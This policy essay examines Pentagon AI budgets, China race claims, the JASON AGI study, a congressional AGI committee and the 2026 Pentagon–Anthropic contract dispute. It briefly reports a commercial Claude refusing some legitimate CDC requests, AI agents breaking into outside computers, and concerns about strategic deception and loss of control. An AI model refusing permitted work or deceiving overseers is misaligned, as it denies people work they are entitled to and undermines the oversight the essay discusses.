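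The Pentagon spends more on AI than the $200 million in its budget item for AI and automation, because some of the drone software is AI, other programs contain AI that the item does not count, and classified projects may contain more. In July 2026 the CDAO awarded Accenture Federal Services an $821 million task order to integrate the department's data, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. But the item's 1.5 percent share indicates that when the Pentagon told Congress it was investing in "autonomy and AI", it meant mostly uncrewed vehicles. The directorate that the CDAO had just abolished once had a larger annual budget than the item for AI and automation.

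For fiscal 2027, Hegseth is seeking $50 billion for drones and robots, nearly four times the 2026 amount, though the two figures may not cover the same things. The 2027 figures are also less certain because they depend heavily on reconciliation, a separate budget procedure through which the administration hopes to add $350 billion to defense. MeriTalk reported that neither the House nor the Senate committee included that sum in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets Pentagon policy.

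Niskanen's model fits drones well. Drones have a unit price and are built in factories in particular congressional districts, and a larger Chinese threat makes legislators value each additional drone more. The armed services also keep the drones, unlike the cranes and railcar kits of the Nunn–Lugar program. Protection against loss of control cannot be counted in units this way, so an agency cannot tell Congress how much more of it another billion dollars would buy.

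Critics of the strategy noted that spending did not quite match the rhetoric. The Cipher Brief complained that Washington kept declaring AI a national security imperative while cutting the agencies and budgets needed to treat it as one. Kozlowskyj saw the same conflict between the threat assessment and the administration's cuts to federal research. Threat-inflation theory makes this mismatch less surprising. Alarm about AI helped sellers of drones, data systems and software licenses, but it did little for government research, which had fewer buyers inside the department.

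### A command for drones

Hegseth's Autonomous Warfare Command is the clearest sign that autonomous weapons have an organization responsible for them. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for a National Defense Authorization Act that would let the Pentagon create a separate combatant command for autonomous systems. The committee wanted to "encourage the Department to adopt the future of warfare". Hegseth announced the command before Congress had passed the bill.

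The services already buy and operate drones, so the command could begin by bringing together existing units, as the Air Force had planned to do with cyberspace. Officers could also learn from the recent war in Ukraine, which had shown how useful cheap drones could be. That gave Congress a reason to pay for drones even if it doubted that the United States was in an AI race.

The Pentagon made a smaller change for AI in general. In November 2025 it cut its list of critical technology areas from 14 to six, and it later put an official in charge of each, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Names Six Tech Area Leaders*. Stanley got "applied artificial intelligence", the use of data, analytics and AI across military operations. None of the six areas is the safety or control of advanced AI, and the AGI committee that Congress ordered the Pentagon to create has no troops and buys no weapons.

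The House passed its NDAA by 219 to 206 on July 22, with a program for the Pentagon to record and fix incidents and vulnerabilities in its AI systems, according to MeriTalk. A system that ignored its operators might well produce such an incident. But the program would cover only the Defense Department's AI, not an accident inside a private company. By late July the Senate had not begun debate on its own bill.

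### How far behind China is

Shanahan, now retired, has himself compared the AI race to the bomber and missile gaps. The anthropologist Roberto González has criticized the technology companies and investors that profit from fear of Chinese AI. The security commentator Jackie Singh made a similar criticism of Hegseth's memorandum in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (2026). She argued that he had treated the race as a given, and that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is winning, so the figures come from people who benefit from them.

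Singh is right about the memorandum, where Hegseth offered no evidence of a race. Her second claim is too strong, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organization, counted at least seven Chinese developers whose downloadable systems could write code, reason and carry out tasks as agents. The center called such systems a "serious and growing threat". Outsiders who doubt that conclusion can run the same tests on Chinese and American models, which nobody outside the intelligence agencies could do with an SS-6 missile in 1960.

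The Cipher Brief reported estimates that in mid-2026 Chinese open models trailed the best American ones by three to six months. The Chinese company DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of that size when it released its V4 model, and the research organization Epoch AI put it closer to seven months. These figures measure the time between an American model reaching some level of performance and a Chinese model matching it. American officials therefore have evidence when they call China a close competitor. In September 1961, satellite pictures reduced the estimated missile gap to almost nothing, but measurements of AI models have confirmed that the American lead is narrow.

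These figures are also incomplete. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China also runs models it has not released, so the true difference might be smaller or larger. American companies hold models back too. Tests of a model do not measure what an army can do with it. The Cipher Brief argued that a lead of a few months is nearly meaningless in war, because armed forces take years to absorb a new technology.

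Suppose American models lead by L months, the American armed forces need u months to put a new model to use, and the Chinese armed forces need c months. The American military lead is then L + c − u. If L is six and both sides take two years, the United States stays six months ahead. If the Americans take a year longer than the Chinese, they are six months behind, even though their companies build the better models. Hegseth's 30-day rule is meant to make u very small, at least for the delivery of new software.

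This is the strongest case for the Pentagon's version of the race argument, and it concerns the adoption of AI, not AGI. Its weakness is that almost nothing is known about how quickly China's military adopts AI. The Cipher Brief reported that Beijing was deploying autonomous drones quickly and could use civilian AI companies to modernize its military. However, its example of DeepSeek's work for the Chinese armed forces was in military health care. Officials who assume that China adopts everything at once will always conclude that the United States is behind, and little public evidence could prove them wrong.

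China's 2017 AI plan aimed for world leadership in AI and an industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, along with laws and ethical norms. These goals are ambitious, but they do not amount to a program to build AGI. Beijing may have secretly adopted such a program later, but nobody who has publicly claimed so has produced evidence for it. The U.S. Air Force made a similar leap in 1960, when it estimated the size of the Soviet missile force largely from what it thought Soviet leaders wanted.

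The charge of threat inflation fits only some of the alarm. It fits the China commission's call for an AGI race, which went well beyond its evidence. It probably also fits Hegseth's image of a wartime arms race, because his own memorandum described an American lead. It does not fit the intelligence agencies, which made modest claims that outside measurements largely support. The Pentagon's demand for speed is harder to judge, because the need for speed depends on how fast the Chinese armed forces will learn to use AI.

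### Why China was the easier danger to name

Every service can claim a part in competing with China, and the CDAO, the new command and the service chiefs each have an official duty to bring AI into the forces faster. Those who warn about China can ask for drones, software and data centers. They also don't have to explain the mission, because the armed forces already exist to stay ahead of rival states.

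Private companies build AI, as they did the technology of cyberspace, but this has not stopped the Pentagon from warning about foreign threats in either field. Intelligence agencies can also claim to know more than the companies about what foreign armies do with AI. Hegseth's strategy treated private investment as an American advantage to be used, and so as a reason for optimism. But private development makes it awkward for the Pentagon to warn about loss of control, because a warning about the companies' products would also be an argument against the department's own purchases.

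Officials probably believe that China is a serious competitor in AI. The intelligence agencies have repeatedly called it one under presidents of both parties. Hegseth also planned to fund some of his projects from a reserve that seems to consist of money withheld from other parts of the budget, which is stronger evidence than any speech. But the cuts to the CDAO and to federal research suggest that the administration did not treat AI as a contest in which every advantage counted.

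AI misuse also involved a foreign enemy, but the Pentagon did not lead the response. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States and China would work on a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. A defense agency has little to gain from cooperating with a rival state, as this plan required. Preventing loss of control might require the same cooperation, but the Pentagon has so far proposed none.

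## What the Pentagon has said and done about AGI

Defense officials who warn about China's progress in AI rarely mention AGI, but the Pentagon once paid for a study of it. In 2016 its research and engineering office asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government and have historically worked in secret, to examine the subject. In *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, which became public in January 2017, JASON explained why the Pentagon could largely set AGI aside. Congress has since ordered the department to take up AGI again.

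### What the Pentagon asked

The office that commissioned the study wanted AGI. It told JASON that robots worked well in structured settings but poorly in the open, uncertain ones that matter most to the armed forces, and that the remedy was to "develop the science base for general machine intelligence".

It then asked four questions. Had researchers made the breakthroughs that general intelligence would need? Could machines now reason and plan in large, partly unknown settings? Did scientists understand social cognition well enough to build machines that users would trust? Could people trust AI systems, and verify that they would do "what we want them to do"? The last question came from a January 2015 open letter about the potential pitfalls of AI, signed by Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others.

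JASON answered mostly no to the first three questions. To the fourth it replied that methods for verifying AI agents were immature and that the Pentagon could help improve them. So the Pentagon asked, in writing, about something close to loss of control seven years before the best-known warnings from AI companies. The scientists treated the problem as ordinary engineering that the field had not yet done.

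### Why JASON set AGI aside

JASON defined AGI as a research area that tries to build machines able to perform any intellectual task a person can and to sustain long-term goals. The area had few researchers and little funding, and JASON thought it had far more publicity than success. JASON wrote that most computer scientists considered talk of "existential threats" "at best uninformed". It quoted a Stanford-based panel that had looked ahead to 2030 and found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humankind.

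JASON's technical argument was that AI was advancing quickly, but in the wrong direction for AGI. Most of the recent successes came from deep learning, in which large networks of simple computing units learn from examples, and JASON thought this method worked one domain at a time. Its best example was the game of Go. In 1997 a New York Times article predicted that a computer beating a human champion would be a sign that machines were approaching real intelligence. Google's AlphaGo beat one in 2016 using neural networks, a massive search through possible moves and a great deal of practice, but JASON saw no breakthrough in general reasoning in that win.

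JASON also thought the Pentagon's own projects had little to do with AGI. A drone that follows complicated rules is "autonomous" in roughly the sense of "automatic", and JASON called such weapons "not even a small step" toward machines that choose their own goals. The Pentagon was then counting on AI for its Third Offset Strategy, a plan to regain a technological lead over rival powers. The plan's five elements ranged from faster-than-human reactions to cooperation between crewed and uncrewed vehicles. JASON concluded that none of them depended on AGI.

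JASON therefore recommended that the Pentagon's spending on AGI be "modest", and that a group of knowledgeable officials keep track of the fastest-moving parts of AI. These judgments were about 2016, when JASON wrote of "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI and called it "not currently" a rapidly advancing area. It also pointed out that neural networks had been neglected for years before they took over the field, so nobody could be certain which neglected subject would revive.

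Accounts of the JASON study quickly dropped its qualifications. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* turned a statement about the present into one about the future. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, went further than JASON had when it summarized the study by saying that sentient machines "may be permanently in the realm of fiction".

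### How the reasons have aged

JASON's claim that deep learning would affect AGI only modestly has held up worst, though JASON had much of the relevant evidence. It estimated that training a network took between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and it reported that accuracy improved with larger networks and larger training sets. Doubling both would quadruple the training time, so hardware was the main limit. JASON nonetheless expected the best systems to be hybrids that combine neural networks with other methods. Companies mostly bought more hardware instead. OpenAI reported that training GPT-3, its 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, some 300 times the top of JASON's range. The model could translate, answer questions and write short programs without separate training for each task.

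As a test, JASON printed a photograph of a street accordionist and said that no machine could discuss the question "Will person B put some money into Person C's tip bag?", though it allowed that a sufficiently wide data set might make this possible. Ordinary chatbots now discuss such pictures, so on this point JASON's caveat was a better forecast than its main conclusion.

Another reason was that nobody had built a machine with long-term goals of its own. This is still arguably true, since people assign AI agents their tasks, even when the agents then work for hours. It is less reassuring now, though, because the agents that broke into outside computers in 2026 did not need goals of their own to cause trouble. JASON's measure of the field's size is out of date, because two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both describe AGI as their aim.

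Other parts have held up. Most of what the Pentagon buys as autonomy does not require AGI, and building a better drone is still not a step toward it. JASON's worries about reliability seem to have held up even better. It described an experiment in which researchers added a faint pattern, invisible to people, to a photograph of a panda. A neural network had labeled the original a panda with 57.7 percent confidence, but it labeled the altered photograph a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. JASON thought such mistakes would probably be intolerable in a weapon and doubted that existing software testing could rule them out.

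JASON could also be too optimistic. It wrote that policy limited self-driving cars more than technology did, but a decade later they still carry passengers in only some cities. Overrating one branch of AI and underrating another in the same report doesn't clearly show bias, and probably reflects how hard the forecasting was.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) returned to the question in 2021. Its *AI in Context* described existing systems as having "narrow and deep competencies" and lacking common-sense reasoning, but included "more general" AI among the lines of research worth following. GPT-3 was already a year old, but it made elementary mistakes, and a careful reader could still have agreed with JASON.

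### What a worried White House did

If political leaders are the reason for the Pentagon's silence about AGI, the Pentagon should have said more under a White House that took the dangers seriously. Under President Biden, parts of the government did pay attention. TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI* described a 2024 report that warned that advanced AI and AGI could, in the worst case, threaten the survival of the human species. The report was written under a contract with the State Department, not the Pentagon, and commissioning it did not commit the government to its conclusions.

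Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI on October 24, 2024. It dealt at length with "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and split the testing of them among agencies. The AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, became the government's main contact with AI companies. It was to arrange voluntary tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, or could carry out malicious acts autonomously. The Energy Department was to test for nuclear and radiological risks, and the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was to run classified tests of cyber abilities.

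The rest of the Pentagon was mainly told to buy and use AI more effectively. A companion framework set limits on that use, including a ban on removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

The Biden administration assigned each agency the danger closest to its existing work. The work closest to loss of control went to a civilian Commerce Department institute that set no defense policy and bought no weapons. Presidents do shape what the Pentagon says about AI, and their influence on other subjects is evident in the 2026 intelligence assessment. But the Pentagon's silence on AGI began under Biden, who had no evident wish to suppress the topic. His division of labor may even have reinforced that silence, since defense officials could reasonably regard runaway AI as the Commerce Department's job. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards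 and Innovation.

### The committee Congress ordered

The next initiative came from Congress. On July 31, 2025, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced a bill that would have made the Pentagon set up a steering committee on AGI (U.S. Senate, *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee*, 2025). The American Institute of Physics' policy tracker lists one co-sponsor, a Democrat (*A bill to require the Secretary of Defense to establish the Artificial*, 2025).

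House and Senate negotiators put a version of the bill into the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*. They kept Rounds's deadline of April 1, 2026, but renamed the committee the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The text became law on December 18, 2025, as U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025).

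Congress named thirteen officials to the committee. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. The other members include the second-ranking officer of each service, the head of the CDAO, the comptroller, and the under secretaries for intelligence, research and purchasing. These officials can move money and give orders, but they all have demanding jobs already, and none is responsible for AGI in particular. Congress did not include the under secretary for policy or anyone from the Commerce or Energy departments, although the defense secretary can add people from elsewhere in the Pentagon.

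The committee has six duties. It must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach AGI. It must forecast, over several time horizons, which technologies could lead to such systems, and examine what rival states are doing, including any attempt to build AGI. It must study how advanced AI would affect the department's own networks and commanders, and recommend defenses against an enemy's AI. It must also develop a strategy for adopting AI that accounts for its risks, including guardrails against misuse and ways for people to override a system.

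That last duty comes closest to addressing loss of control, but it covers only AI that the Pentagon has chosen to use. Congress did not ask what the armed forces should do if a private company lost control of its own system. Congress also did not define AGI, so the committee must agree on a definition or leave it in dispute.

Congress gave the committee no money but asked it to estimate "broad resource requirements", covering funds, staff and infrastructure. The estimate will be hard to use in the fiscal 2028 budget because the report is due on January 31, 2027, and presidents normally send Congress their budget in early February, after the Pentagon has drawn up its request. Any new program would probably have to wait for the fiscal 2029 budget, and the committee expires on December 31, 2027. Even the Nunn–Lugar program waited about two years for its own appropriation.

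It is unclear whether the committee has met. Congress required it to meet every three months, so if it was created on the deadline, it should have met at least twice by October 2026. Congress did not require the Pentagon to announce the meetings, but it did require the deputy secretary to publish the unclassified part of the report.

### A proposal for an owner

In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed a much more detailed plan. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have given the CDAO an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" and changed the law governing the office to make preparing for AGI part of its basic purpose.

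Harrigan proposed defining AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts in many fields, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, persuasion, research and self-improvement. Under the proposal, the CDAO would sort systems into tiers, with attention to "model autonomy" and "strategic deception". It would run war games about AGI crises, then write plans for coordinating with AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters. It would also report where the Pentagon lacked the authority to act, the kind of gap that the Eligible Receiver exercise had exposed in 1997.

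Under the amendment, at least half of the technical employees would need graduate-level training or equivalent experience, and some would spend 90 days or more at AI laboratories. Generals and admirals would take a course covering "safety, alignment, and control challenges".

Most of the text, however, concerned China. The CDAO would set up a cell to watch Chinese AI, keep a classified database of Chinese programs and people, and develop countermeasures. It would also assess whether the Pentagon should run its own "centralized, highly secure" project to develop AGI. Such a project is the only item in the plan that a service might want very much, because it would bring buildings, computers, contracts and a chain of command. An office that hoped to run it would have strong reason to describe a rival's progress in alarming terms, much more than an office that hoped only to run war games.

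Harrigan did not ask for a specific sum either. Submitting an amendment to the Rules Committee does not guarantee a vote, and it is unclear whether his reached the House floor or survived in another form. The defense bill the House passed in July does contain the separate program for recording incidents in the Pentagon's own AI.

### Three people in ten posts

The Pentagon already had an office for a related problem, the failure of the military's own AI systems. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division helps the services apply six tenets for building AI that people can oversee, test and monitor. It has no assignment to study AGI, but that work would require much of the same expertise.

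On October 14, 2026, GAO published an audit of that work. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the division had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February. The department had not finished 29 of the 64 efforts in its responsible-AI plan as of April. CDAO officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the reorganization. When the reorganization began in 2025, an official promised that the CDAO would carry out its statutory duties "without disruption", according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. The promise may never have covered the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, said they came from a memo and "not a department instruction" in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

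GAO also asked ten parts of the department about ten of its more than 300 AI projects. Respondents for six projects had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four projects had requirements that did not match the tenets, and respondents for three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Most respondents had taken at least first steps toward following the tenets. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

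The division's council of representatives from across the department stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025. Officials said other work had taken priority, including guidance on generative AI. The council still has no charter, and GAO thought it might lapse again. The AGI committee faces the same risk, because a group of busy people with no staff of its own will stop meeting when its members have more urgent work, though the quarterly schedule in Section 1535 gives it some protection.

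People had been leaving the whole office for months, so the vacancies do not prove that officials were indifferent to safety in particular. Still, ten salaries are tiny beside a $13.4 billion request for autonomy and AI, and the department could have filled the posts if it had wanted to. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to staff the division and write the charter, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. It had also partly agreed with an earlier GAO recommendation, still open, to make someone responsible for identifying its AI workforce.

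| Body | Status | People | Money | Task closest to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Division | Working | 3 of 10 posts filled in February 2026 | Not given | Testing and monitoring the military's own AI |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Due by April 1, 2026; ends December 31, 2027 | 13 senior officials with other jobs | None in Section 1535 | Ways for people to override AI the Pentagon uses |
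| AGI Preparedness Initiative | House proposal, June 2026 | No number set | None in the amendment | War games and response plans for AGI crises |

### The case that the doubt was sound

JASON's doubts were respectable in 2017, and serious people have since raised others. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who studies military technology, and the economist Avi Goldfarb made one of the best arguments in *International Security* in 2022. They treated AI as a way to make prediction easier. As prediction gets easier, the things it depends on become more valuable, chiefly good data and people who can judge what matters. Wartime data is bad because enemies hide and deceive, and commanders often disagree about aims. An army that adopts AI may therefore need human judgment more than before, which would give generals little reason to plan around machines that replace it.

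Lindsay and Goldfarb were writing about the AI that existed at the time, which they distinguished from AGI. Their argument is a good reason to expect AI to disappoint on the battlefield. It applies much less to the worry that a system might escape its developers' control on a company's own computers, where data are plentiful and there is no combat.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had both worked on AI policy at the Pentagon when they published "The Cost of the AGI Delusion" in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2025. They argued that Americans fixated on reaching AGI first were neglecting the slower work of spreading existing AI through the economy and the armed forces, where China was concentrating its efforts. Hegseth's strategy, released four months later, followed similar priorities. Their argument is a serious objection to a Manhattan Project for AGI, but a weaker one to a small group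 that watches for danger, which would take almost no resources from adoption and might even help it. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", since testing shows soldiers what a system can and cannot do.

### The case for preparing anyway

Mark Beall, who directed AI strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, now works for an advocacy group that wants the government to prepare for AGI. In 2025 he told a House committee on China that the country should compete with Beijing and prepare for AI systems that their makers might fail to control. His career is some evidence that officials inside the Pentagon could see the problem, though he made this argument in public after he had left.

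RAND, which has done research for the armed forces since the 1940s, has made AGI a respectable subject among defense analysts. In February 2025 its researchers Jim Mitre and Joel Predd described five problems that AGI could create for national security: a sudden decisive weapon, a general shift in national power, amateurs able to build weapons of mass destruction, artificial entities that act on their own, and instability between states. They did not claim to know when or whether AGI would come, and argued that officials should plan under that uncertainty. RAND has since set up a Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which helped commission the volume of essays by Kreps and colleagues. The volume's summary assumes that humanity is approaching the ability to build AGI, which doubters would dispute.

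The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because doubt about AGI can justify keeping a program small without justifying having no program. Suppose preparation costs *c* dollars a year and would prevent a fraction *f* of the loss *L* from an AI disaster. It is worth the money if the chance of a disaster in a given year is greater than *c*/(*fL*). Ten people at an assumed $300,000 each cost $3 million a year. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and their work would prevent 1 percent of that loss, the chance needs to exceed only 0.03 percent a year. A person could share most of JASON's doubts and still think the chance is higher than that.

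However, a critic of threat inflation should distrust this kind of calculation, because a large enough *L* would justify preparing for anything. Advocates of weapons programs have often reasoned this way. The weakest term is *f*. If nobody at the Pentagon could do anything useful about a runaway system, *f* is zero and no probability is high enough to justify preparing. Advocates of preparation therefore have to show what the ten people would do. War games and a list of missing legal authorities are plausible answers, since they cost little and would be useful even if AGI never arrived. A Pentagon project to build AGI would need a much stronger argument.

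### Where AGI fits in the department

No part of the Pentagon is responsible for dealing with the danger of AGI. The steering committee comes closest, but it is temporary, has no budget and divides responsibility among officials from every service. The Pentagon also has no procurement line for the problem. Harrigan's amendment shows what a purchase might look like, but its most expensive item, a government AGI project, would probably lead agencies to say more about China and less about loss of control.

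Private companies build the technology. JASON foresaw this when it wrote that only large organizations with big data sets and many processors could do cutting-edge research. Harrigan's staff exchanges were meant to give the Pentagon some of those companies' knowledge.

The CDAO's mission is also a poor fit. The 2021 memo that set up the office made its chief the senior official for "strengthening and integrating" data and AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. Stanley (2026) introduced his testimony to a House subcommittee that May, *Written Statement for the Record*, as an account of how the office was "equipping" its users. An office that exists to speed up the use of AI can easily take on some testing, but it would have a harder time considering whether the technology is safe to develop at all.

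### Judgment or neglect

The hardest of the five questions here is whether officials believed in the danger, because they would be silent whether they doubted it or had paid it no attention. Someone who has weighed a danger and dismissed it, unlike someone who never considered it, can usually show written reasons, say what period the judgment covers, name evidence that would change it, and show that they looked again when such evidence arrived.

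JASON gave the reasons. It took its time frame from the Stanford panel, which had looked ahead to 2030, and its caveats about the present show that it expected the situation to change. It didn't name any event that should prompt a reassessment, but GPT-3 was an obvious candidate because it undercut the claim that progress came one domain at a time. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, was another.

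The public record contains no other Pentagon study of this kind. The missile-gap estimates were badly wrong, but they gave figures that anyone with a clearance could track as they changed. The department has published nothing about AGI that includes a date or a probability that a later reader could check.

A classified assessment of AGI may exist, since those missile estimates were secret for decades. Officials may also have reread the JASON report every year and found it persuasive without writing anything down. But the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy did not mention AGI, and Congress, not the department, asked for the new review. On the present evidence, the Pentagon started with a reasoned judgment about AGI and then failed to keep it up to date.

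The steering committee's report should be the best evidence so far. If the department's doubts are reasoned, the report would include a definition of AGI, a range of dates, and what would change the department's mind. If the committee finds loss of control unlikely and explains why, that would strongly support the rival explanation, reasonable doubt. If the report covers only adoption and China, that would suggest neglect, or a way of thinking about AGI in which the question does not come up.

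## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's best-known dispute over AI safety was about models it already used, not AGI. Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that operate without human control. Defense Secretary Hegseth declared the company a risk to national security. Anthropic has since challenged the decision in two courts, with opposite results.

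The dispute is a good test of how agencies behave when they buy a technology they did not build. The Air Force gained from describing Soviet missiles as dangerous because the threat strengthened the case for its own missiles. But an agency that calls a company's product dangerous has to explain why it is buying that product.

### A contract with two conditions

The fullest account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and based her chronology mainly on undisputed facts.

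American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects. In July 2025 the CDAO gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon agreed to rules that were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed it to use Claude to conduct offensive cyber operations and analyze foreign intelligence. But the rules always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could enforce these two bans only as terms of a contract, because it could not see how officials used Claude on their own systems.

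In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Hegseth made this a general policy in his January 2026 strategy, ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be much of a limit. The first reason concerns the failure of a military's own AI, while the second is a political argument about how a government might use AI that works well. Amodei has also warned about far more powerful systems, and in September he called for slower AI development, but the contract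 dispute was not about loss of control.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that the department had many other vendors and that none of them would ever have a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might treat Claude as essential to national defense and compel the company to supply it under the Defense Production Act.

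Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even unrelated business. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time.

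The formal justification came later. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had negotiated with Amodei and also oversaw the CDAO. On March 2 he wrote a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Hegseth signed the determination on March 3. On March 4 Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The department then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

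Michael wrote in the memorandum that the risk had grown during the negotiations, when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law and again when it asked for a role in approving operations. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. If he described the meeting correctly, a commander had good reason to object. His other complaints were weaker. He said that Anthropic had become hostile in the press and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, though Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

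### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how differences in the laws' wording led to different results.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, extraction of data, or other manipulation |
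| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Designation unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

Lin ruled that Hegseth had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that the department's lawyers had largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude and had conceded that the model was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. That left only the claim that the company was untrustworthy. She agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its appeal, also stated that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms.

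The appeals court considered a narrower question, whether Anthropic could "manipulate" Claude, within the meaning of the 2018 law, by training it to refuse certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas held that it could. The company's good intentions did not matter because the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the opinion quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

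The two courts were describing different stages when they seemed to disagree about whether Anthropic can control Claude. The company cannot reach the model after delivery, when it is a fixed file, but training has already determined what the model will refuse, and a buyer may not discover every refusal in testing. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude, not the one built for national security work, refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Still, the Pentagon's fear of unexpected refusals had some basis, but the claim that Anthropic could shut Claude down in the middle of a battle did not.

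The case is still open. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but Hegseth's ban on all other business with Anthropic has no legal force.

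### The NSA and Mythos

On April 7, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company gave selected organizations access so they could repair their systems. According to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA began deploying Mythos at about that time. One part of the Defense Department was therefore adopting a new Anthropic model while the rest had orders to remove the company's products. On April 17, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos.

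Michael defended the distinction. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost that draws on CNBC's reporting, he said in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" for the whole government because it could find and patch weaknesses in networks. In November he said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for anything Anthropic refused to allow. That statement does not rule out other uses.

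Lin saw this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage, and the government offered her no evidence to explain the inconsistency. One possible explanation is that an NSA engineer can check whether a flaw reported by Mythos exists before acting on it, while an officer who gets a recommendation about a target during a battle may have only seconds to check it. A supplier the Pentagon distrusts is therefore less dangerous in the first job. Officials could have used this argument to justify removing Claude from some systems, but it fits badly with Trump's order that every agency stop using Anthropic.

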